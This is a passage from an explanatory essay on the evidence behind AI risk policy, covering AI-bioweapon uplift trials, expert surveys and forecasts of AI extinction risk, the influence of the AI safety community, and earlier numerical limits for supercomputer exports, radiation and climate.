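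Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. One explanation is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, which SecureBio and RAND found when they later analysed the participants' conversations, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. The result is less likely to last if wrong advice was the cause, because better models will probably make fewer mistakes but won't improve anyone's manual skill. Companies have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025.

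### Did policy run ahead of the evidence?

Policy on AI and biological weapons clearly preceded the evidence in 2023, when the executive order on AI came three months before the first controlled results. By 2025, evidence supported the concern that AI helps with knowledge and planning, but the best laboratory trial still hasn't shown that novices with AI complete the lab work more often than novices without it.

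Whether it was a mistake to act early depends on how much harm a measure does if AI turns out to help attackers very little. The order mostly required companies to report, so it would do little harm in that case. Anthropic's filters do more, since they sometimes block legitimate researchers, but they are narrow and the company can turn them off. A ban on open-weight models in 2023 would have been much harder to defend, because it would have taken useful tools from many people based on an exercise that had no comparison group.

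The measures that have lasted best don't depend on uplift. The Trump administration, whose officials dismissed other fears about rapid progress, kept the concern about biological weapons in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan encouraged open-weight models and warned that AI could give malicious people new ways to make harmful biological agents. Its main remedy was to have federally funded institutions order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. By November 2026 the government had imposed new rules on such orders. Soice and colleagues had recommended universal screening in 2023, and noted that specialists had known of its importance since 2006. Screening also stops attackers who don't use AI, so it would be worth having even if the true uplift were zero.

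Spending on research is similarly easy to justify. In autumn 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of its job is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

Some public warnings still go well beyond what the trials found. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, which develops tests of models' knowledge of virology, says he anticipates a breakthrough moment for AI in biology and "potentially" a large-scale bioweapon incident within a year. None of the published experiments supports a date. Biological attacks have also been very rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about 0.02%, not the 0.0001% they report), with a median death toll of zero. This low rate is only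 partly reassuring, though, if it was due to a shortage of skill that AI could reduce.

RAND researchers argued in August 2026 that waiting until more advanced threats are "undeniable will be waiting too long", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. They may well be right, but the same argument could justify keeping any precaution forever, whatever the trials find. Anthropic's promise to reconsider its safeguards is a partial answer, provided that someone outside the company can see the evidence. The 2023 essay's complaint was that nobody could. In 2026 SecureBio published what it called the first outside review of the unredacted chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. SecureBio had helped develop some of Anthropic's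 tests, so a second reviewer without that connection would be useful.

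## Expert surveys, public statements and the community that carries them into government

Nobody can run a trial to find out whether AI will cause human extinction, so people who argue about the danger often cite what experts believe. The best-known figures come from surveys of AI researchers and a 2022 forecasting tournament, and they vary greatly depending on how the question is worded and who is asked. The best-known warning, a one-sentence statement from May 2023, contains no figure. A small, well-funded network of people worried about AI helped bring these opinions to governments' attention. It competed with other groups, including companies that lobbied against regulation, and lost some of the larger fights.

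### Five per cent or ten?

In the summer of 2022 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, emailed about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", was 5%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

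The "e.g." allows for other disasters, so AI Impacts also asked smaller groups more direct questions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated those questions in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted.

| Event | Median in 2022 (answers) | Median in 2023 (answers) |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (149) | 5% (1,321) |
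| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 10% (162) | 10% (661) |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | – | 5% (655) |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't logically be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways those advances could cause it. Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the higher estimate for loss of control might be noise, or might reflect people's tendency to find a more specific story more likely. The gap was just as large in 2023 with several times as many answers, so noise is now the weaker explanation.

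Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better than humans, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the 50% date was 2116. A speaker can cite either date from the same survey, depending on whether they want AI overtaking people to sound close or distant.

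Low response rates add another doubt, because people who answer may differ from people who don't. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues checked this for a similar 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The respondents had published less influential work than the non-respondents and were more likely to be academics, but these differences don't show which group worried more about AI. The respondents' median answer to a similar question about extremely bad outcomes was 2%.

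Grace and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and warn that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave the danger at least a 10% chance. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that many publishing researchers take the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large it is.

### The superforecasters' 0.38%

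The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war or other threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting events up to two years away. They forecast alone, then in teams. They earned money for good arguments and for predicting other participants' answers, because forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay for accuracy.

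In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The AI Impacts questions also covered permanent disempowerment and mostly had no deadline, so the tournament's 3% and the AI Impacts survey's 5% are estimates of different events.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) says that "few minds were changed", and the peer-reviewed *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially moved the other. One possible reason is how the organisers found their experts. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the world's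 most serious risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The format of the question may also affect people's estimates. In a separate survey of college graduates, the organisers showed some respondents examples of very unlikely events with their odds, such as one in a million, before asking about AI. This group's estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, who had already thought about the subject, but the tournament had not tested this.

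By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the shorter-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across the whole tournament, however, people who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly, so these results don't show that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction.

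### From the survey to the speech

In March 2023 the historian Yuval Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 researchers had taken the 2022 survey, and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Only the question about losing control had a median of 10%, and 162 people had answered it. The article applied their answers to the whole sample and left out the question's wording, which had produced the higher figure.

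In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people with different reasons for concern could agree to it. It is also partly a claim about priorities, on which AI researchers have no special expertise.

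Politicians quoted the statement within months. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her State of the Union speech that September as an example of the "very real threats" from AI, without mentioning experts who disagreed. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted it in October but added that people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. After holding hearings, a House of Commons committee listed the "existential challenge" last of twelve challenges that AI governance had to address. At Sunak's AI summit in November, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not extinction. The claim reached an official document in a vaguer, weaker form that was easier to defend.

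Some of the certainty came from people writing for the general public. Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied 31 prominent texts on AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. They argue that both enthusiasts and pessimists presented expectations about the future in ways that left voters little to decide. They chose the texts by hand, so the study can't show how common such writing was.

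### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't use these probabilities, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic has to offer past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Car insurers have past cases, because many similar drivers have had accidents. Forecasters of large asteroid impacts have a theory that combines physics with the record of smaller impacts. Extinction by AI has no precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement.

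People might still trust a forecaster with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary questions reveals almost nothing about skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event, and another who knows it too but never gives less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only 1% of questions, and only slightly. Under a common scoring rule, the number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart is roughly:

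N ≈ 1 / ε⁴

Here ε is the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give. With ε at 0.01, N is 100 million.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters in the example predict different events. If both predicted the same events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%, a rough calculation suggests about a thousand events would be enough. Researchers could run such a test, but it would have to use other kinds of rare event, and skill at predicting those might not carry over to AI.

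Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to go into AI research. They deliberately leave out reasons why the estimates might be too low, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their numbers. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it doesn't help estimate the probability.

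Their best evidence that the numbers don't improve decisions is a remark by Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. That is five times the median AI expert's estimate in the tournament and about 40 times the median superforecaster's. Officials who treat such a number as an expression of optimism or pessimism will gain little from its precision.

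### Hickman's reply

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answered that everyone who discusses AI policy is forecasting anyway. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk, and she asks by how much. People interpret words such as "negligible" differently, so a number at least makes the disagreement visible. She also thinks the exact probability matters less than how it changes. If one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, they can still agree in advance on what would alarm them both, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day.

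Hickman's example of a useful forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021 and about 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators still predicted it wouldn't happen. Hickman worked for Metaculus and had co-written the account of the tournament, so she had both experience with the method and a stake in it.

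The Ukraine example supports forecasting in general more than it supports forecasts of extinction. Forecasters could track troop movements, and they learned within weeks whether they were right. But this objection doesn't apply to Hickman's point about agreeing on warning signs, because that point doesn't depend on anyone's starting probability being correct.

The two sides have since found some common ground. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) with Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who helped to run the tournament. The panel asks 339 experts each month for forecasts precise enough to check. The median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of American working hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later wave asked the harder question of how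 likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population.

### Is AI safety an epistemic community?

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in 1992 to explain how experts, such as those who studied the ozone layer, could influence governments without holding power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes his definition of such a community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge" about it. Its members also share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project.

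Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, concluded that the whole AI community of researchers, engineers and campaigners met this definition. The 2023 survey suggests that this group is too divided to qualify. About 35% of respondents thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% the current speed. More than half also said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. However, 70% agreed that society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

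The narrower group of people working to prevent AI catastrophes fits better. Its members share values and many beliefs about causes, and most want governments to oversee the leading companies. They disagree about whether to pause AI development or slow it. Their expertise has only recently gained recognition. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger of the University of Montreal recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

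The claim that "AI experts" fear extinction gets its authority from the larger of these two groups, but the smaller one supplies most of the arguments and nearly all of the policy proposals.

Belfield also listed five conditions under which such communities tend to persuade governments. The issue is new and uncertain, and the experts have access to decision-makers, respected data, a cohesive coalition and a chance to act early, before party politics takes over. Nearly all of these conditions held in 2023; the exception was the data on extinction, which were opinions. Belfield expected the opportunity for influence to shrink as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject more political, which is roughly what happened after the Trump administration took office in 2025.

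### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The most detailed critical account of the network comes from a 2024 study led by Shazeda Ahmed, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Ahmed and colleagues wanted to know how the community maintains itself and produces knowledge. They didn't test whether its claims about AI were true. They described four places where its members form and spread their ideas:

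- **Web forums and career advice.** A student might join a university club, read the forums and end up in a job at an AI company.
- **Forecasting.** Members put probabilities on catastrophe and on the arrival of advanced AI.
- **Research papers.** Many appear first on the community's own websites.
- **Prize competitions.** In 2022, for example, the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its own probabilities about AI.

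The fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed that November. Ahmed and colleagues note that the community kept going without the money, which counts against the idea that one donor created the concern.

Ahmed's group sees these practices as parts of a single culture in which moral convictions and factual claims support each other. A forecast can encourage a funder to pay for research, and the research can then inform the next forecast. This resembles the incentives Greenberg described among muscle disease researchers, but Ahmed's group did not trace individual claims through citations as he did. They also chose not to examine rival communities in depth, so their study can show that this community is organised but not whether it is more organised than others.

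Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, but nine discussed their own limitations seriously. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. If the pattern holds, the community's papers usually state their caveats, and those missing from policy documents must have been dropped after the papers were written.

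### Grants, fellowships and government jobs

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. Transformer reports that the organisation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet was criticising the field that supports it.

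Some of the money has paid for people to work in government. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellows worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks while Congress was considering AI legislation. Fellows can influence a bill by deciding which experts a legislator meets. Outsiders rarely learn of such choices, so it is hard to say how much difference the fellows made.

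People also move between companies, nonprofits and government. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, which started the project that became METR. He then led safety at the US government's institute for testing AI. His wife is a senior adviser on AI at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. Few people outside this circle know how to test a frontier model. But an official who consults a company, a nonprofit evaluator and a government institute may not get three independent opinions.

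### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Von der Leyen had suggested something similar in a speech, modelled on the UN's climate panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who had signed the extinction statement, became the report's chair, and Britain's AI institute provides the staff. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and some 30 governments chose members of its advisory panel.

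The senior advisers on the report's first edition included Narayanan and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly. Given those contributors, it would be too simple for a critic to call the report the network's most successful channel on the grounds that it puts governments' names on the concerns of a few researchers. The report also doesn't recommend policies or give an overall probability of catastrophe. Unlike a survey, it has to describe disagreements in words, and officials who cite it for a specific danger can at least look up how strong the evidence was.

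### Did companies shape the claims?

In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West made a different accusation, that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. In nuclear power, society set limits and engineers had to show that they had met them. Khlaaf and West say AI companies instead appeal to an arms race and to speculative existential risks, and replace established safety terms with vague ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism" and think it has lowered the standards for military uses of AI.

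Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, go further and treat debates about safety and regulation as "decoys" that, whoever starts them, draw attention away from the companies' growing wealth and power. That may be a fair warning about attention, but the theory is hard to test. If warnings, criticism and regulation can all serve the companies, almost nothing a company does would count against it.

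The lobbying record supports part of the accusation. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and three weeks later *Time* reported that the company had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category. Khlaaf and West would expect a company to talk about a distant danger while resisting obligations on its current products. But many of the companies also fought SB 1047, which addressed the catastrophes they had warned about, and that would be odd if they had promoted fear of AI mainly to win rules that suited them. Anthropic's draft federal bill fits the accusation better, since its threshold could have burdened smaller rivals.

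### Which side had more influence?

The case that a small network gained outsized influence is strongest for 2023. The extinction statement, Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley summit came within about five months, when few legislators had fixed views on AI. But those who make this case rarely compare the network with its opponents.

Opponents of regulation were well organised too. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, more than 450 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, though not all of them opposed regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for candidates who favour lighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in early 2026. Coefficient Giving's $205 million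 is larger than either sum, but much of it pays for research and training.

The laws suggest that neither side dominated. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Trump revoked the executive order, but California and New York then passed narrower laws that kept the 10^26 threshold. There is better evidence that the network put catastrophic risk on the agenda than that it determined how governments responded.

Part of the explanation may be that the network had little to offer once governments asked for details. The 2023 proposal on frontier AI admitted that its definition was too imprecise for regulation. Navaie points out that a civil aviation regulator can require catastrophic failures to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours because engineers have the data to check. Nobody has comparable data for AI, and Navaie doesn't think such a number would make sense yet. Legislators who wanted a rule they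 could enforce were left with compute thresholds and transparency requirements.

None of this shows whether the community's claims are right. The ozone experts were also a network with shared beliefs and good access to governments, and the evidence confirmed their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider the community alarmist, accept that a view isn't wrong merely because it is unorthodox. Critics have networks too. Ahmed, whose study Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, was their colleague at Princeton and gave feedback on the paper their essay is based on. Anyone who discounts the AI safety community for being close-knit would have to discount some of its critics for the same reason.

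## Numerical limits in earlier policy: supercomputers, radiation and climate

Governments wrote numerical limits into rules on uncertain evidence long before they set compute thresholds for AI. An earlier case is comparable if officials based a number on an uncertain relation, put it into rules, and then kept or changed it in light of later events. US limits on supercomputer exports are the closest match, because they also used computing power as a proxy for danger. Radiation limits and the goal of keeping global warming below 2 °C are less similar. Radiation regulators rely on an assumed straight-line relation between dose and cancer, and the climate goal is a commitment between governments that binds no company directly.

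### Supercomputer export controls

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries. Personal computers then became too numerous to track, and officials had to decide which machines still counted as supercomputers. Under a 1984 agreement, the US and Japan controlled a list of about ten named models. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, reports that the two countries replaced the list in 1991 with a speed threshold of 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second).

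MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated it from a computer's design, without running a test. They counted arithmetic on whole numbers as well as floating-point operations, and gave less weight to calculations on shorter numbers, so a 32-bit operation counted two-thirds as much as a 64-bit one. Unlike training compute, MTOPS measured a machine's peak speed.

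The limit rose repeatedly, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) describe in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress. From 1996 on, the main figures below apply to countries such as China and Russia.

| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
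| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 (announced) | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

Between 1991 and 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. Many new desktop computers in 2004 would have exceeded the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in Russia, since most ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1991, the year the US and Japan adopted fixed thresholds for supercomputers, an appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* called such thresholds obsolete.

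### The basic-premises test

Goodman and colleagues argued that the controls rested on three basic premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers.
2. Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
3. High-performance computers have features that make effective control possible.

The controls would have no purpose without the first two premises and wouldn't work without the third. The policy also required the less obvious assumption that processing power matters most for these problems and that one measure captures it.

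The researchers then turned the premises into a test that a proposed limit could fail. They estimated a lower bound, L, the speed below which computers would spread whatever governments did. They judged this from such things as a machine's size, the number sold and the number of dealers. The upper bound, U, was the lowest speed above L at which important military uses began. A limit T makes sense only if:

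L ≤ T ≤ U

In mid-1995 they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of uses, in weapons research and development, began at about 7,000, and another, in military operations such as battlefield surveillance, began at about 10,000. A limit could therefore be set above L and below both groups. But they expected L to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, so controls would soon be unable to prevent either group of uses, although new uses might appear at higher speeds.

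They recommended reviewing both bounds at least once a year. They suspected that most military uses would run on uncontrollable machines by 2000, and warned that the government "should not delude itself" that the policy was slowing such uses abroad.

### What the auditors found

The Clinton administration relied on the Stanford study when it raised the limits in January 1996. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined that decision in *Export Controls* (1998). The GAO found that the study had no empirical evidence for calling computers uncontrollable and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The study's principal author said the government lacked the data for such an assessment. The study had recommended collecting it, but officials raised the limits without waiting. They also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000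 MTOPS for military buyers when the study had classed anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable. Export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997.

By 2000, buyers could get around the limit by linking many cheap computers into a cluster. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO called the system ineffective because clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Government experts and industry representatives told the auditors that MTOPS was outdated and invalid as a basis for licensing. But officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said clusters were harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match stand-alone machines.

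The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a request from a coalition of computer companies. In its justification to Congress, the Bush administration predicted that servers of that speed would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten manufacturers. When GAO contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a server. Officials had mostly taken the industry's word that the limit had become pointless, though that claim needed evidence as much as the claim that the computers were dangerous.

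President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the controls because there was no meaningful standard for them. A 1997 law prevented him, so the government kept using a measure its own experts had rejected.

### The replacement of MTOPS in 2006

The replacement came in April 2006, after the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, had agreed on a new formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS failed to separate cheap mass-market systems from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for national security. Counting operations on short numbers had also overstated the scientific power of ordinary machines by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only calculations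 on long numbers:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

V is the speed of a computer's vector processors and N the speed of its other processors, both in trillions of 64-bit floating-point operations per second. The limit of 0.75 therefore allowed up to about 0.83 trillion operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for one without vector processors.

Officials improved the formula but explained the number no better than before. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 over the alternatives, because nobody had recorded the steps. Officials have since had to raise this limit too, for example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). A single NVIDIA A100 chip from 2020, which performs 9.7 trillion 64-bit operations per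 second, scores about 2.9, nearly four times the 2006 limit for a whole computer.

### Radiation and the linear no-threshold model

Scientists agree that high doses of radiation cause cancer, but they dispute what happens at low doses. Under the linear no-threshold model, the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however small:

extra risk = k × dose

The constant k is estimated mainly from data on people who received larger doses, such as survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. A 2006 report from the US National Academies estimated that a dose of 10,000 millirem would cause cancer in about one person in 100. The US limit on a member of the public's dose from licensed facilities is 100 millirem a year. Under the model, one year at that limit causes about one case of cancer per 10,000 people.

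Nobody can check that figure directly. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that about 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point. Among 100,000 people who each received 100 millirem, the model predicts ten extra cases on top of about 40,000, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 155. Even if researchers knew the normal cancer rate exactly, they would have to follow nearly 100 million people before the extra cases equalled two standard deviations of chance variation.

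The model has been the foundation of radiation rules since the 1950s, according to Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos*. In 1956 a panel of geneticists at the National Academy of Sciences recommended it for hereditary damage. Regulators later added a duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even below the legal limits. This duty follows from the model because any reduction in dose is beneficial if every dose does some harm.

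When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) last overhauled its rules in 1991, it listed the straight line as a key assumption. It chose the limit for workers, now 5,000 millirem a year, so that their risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer would roughly equal the risk of death in other industries. The limit is also partly a judgement, but unlike the 0.75 for computers, it has a published reason that people can dispute.

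### Why regulators kept the model

Critics of the model want regulators to treat radiation below some threshold as harmless. Idaho National Laboratory researchers argued in July 2025 that cells repair damage from low doses, and that studies had generally not found statistically significant harm below 10,000 millirem received slowly. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) reports that the researchers would keep the current limit of 5,000 millirem for workers and set the limit for the public at 500.

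The argument about cell repair deserves a biological answer. The lack of statistically significant results is weaker evidence, because studies can't detect harm as small as the model predicts at very low doses. People who treat this lack of results as proof of safety repeat the mistake made with the early trials of AI and biological weapons.

In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the linear no-threshold model, partly on the theory that small doses of radiation are beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021. The Hindu's *NRC backs Linear No-Threshold model for radiation safety* quotes the agency as finding no convincing evidence of a threshold and acknowledging that "uncertainty and lack of consensus persist". The agency therefore kept the model openly as a precaution, without treating the science as settled.

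### The reopening of 2025 and 2026

President Trump reopened the question in May 2025 with an executive order. In it he criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis", as quoted by the American Institute of Physics, and told the NRC to reconsider the model and ALARA and to consider fixed limits instead. He also set a goal of raising nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The administration wants more electricity partly for AI data centres.

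The NRC responded in July 2026 by proposing to keep the linear model but delete ALARA, the duty based on it. Lawyers at Holland & Knight explain in Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) that the agency reaffirmed the model because the evidence did not support a safe threshold. They add that little new evidence had appeared since 2021 and that keeping the model makes the rule easier to defend in court. The NRC would also keep the main dose limits, but let some workers exceed the annual limit in special circumstances. In place of ALARA, it would require specific measures that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

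The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists replied that without ALARA, companies would lose an incentive to keep reducing doses that are already below the limits. If the linear no-threshold model is right, Lyman's concern is valid, though the extra risk to each person would probably be small.

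The savings may be small too. In *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the agency estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that radiation rules are stalling nuclear power, unless most of the benefit would come from future reactors that the estimate leaves out. The rule could take effect in early 2027. Fortune (2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA at its own sites.

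### One climate range from 1979 to 2021

Climate sensitivity is how much the planet eventually warms if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubles. In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Syukuro Manabe, one of the modellers the panel consulted, said that his own model gave 2 °C, that James Hansen's gave 4 °C, and that Charney allowed half a degree of error at each end.

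The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, repeated Charney's range in 1990, although the models of the time gave results from 1.9 to 5.2 °C. It raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to 1.5 °C in 2013. By then the range was also based on measured warming and evidence from past climates, and it formally meant that there was at least a 66% chance that the true value lay inside it.

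Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues studied this stability in 1998 and called the range an "anchoring device". Modellers, IPCC authors and policy advisers could all keep using the same two numbers, whether they understood them as a spread of model results or as expert judgement. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, treats climate sensitivity as an especially stable example of an idea that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means.

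In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the range to 2.5–4 °C by combining several kinds of evidence, and did not simply follow the newest models, some of which gave more than 5 °C. This is some evidence that the range had not stayed the same, while its basis changed, merely because scientists were reluctant to depart from a familiar answer. The new range lies entirely inside the old one, so the estimate from Charney's panel has held up well even though the panel had little evidence.

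### How 2 °C became a treaty goal

The 2 °C limit began as a rule of thumb. *History of the 2°C climate target* (Randalls, 2010) traces it to how scientists and economists simplified the climate problem from the 1970s onwards. The economist William Nordhaus observed that warming of more than 2 or 3 °C would take the climate outside its range over several hundred thousand years. He called this way of setting a standard deeply unsatisfactory.

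European Union ministers adopted a 2 °C limit on warming in 1996, the G8 countries recognised it in 2009, and the UN climate talks adopted it in 2010. By then it had become a "fully political target", according to *2°C* (2011), a history of the goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C.

Nordhaus's doubt had dropped out of the discussion, but scientists still objected. Reto Knutti and colleagues wrote in 2016 that no scientific assessment had clearly defended 2 °C as safe, and that science alone couldn't settle the question. People have to decide how much damage they will accept, and for whom.

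The goal also depends on climate sensitivity. If S is the sensitivity and C the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone is approximately:

warming = S × log₂(C / 280)

Here 280 is the concentration before industrialisation. Setting the warming at 2 °C gives the concentration that would eventually cause it.

| Climate sensitivity | Carbon dioxide that eventually causes 2 °C of warming |
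|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 706 parts per million |
| 2.5 °C | 488 |
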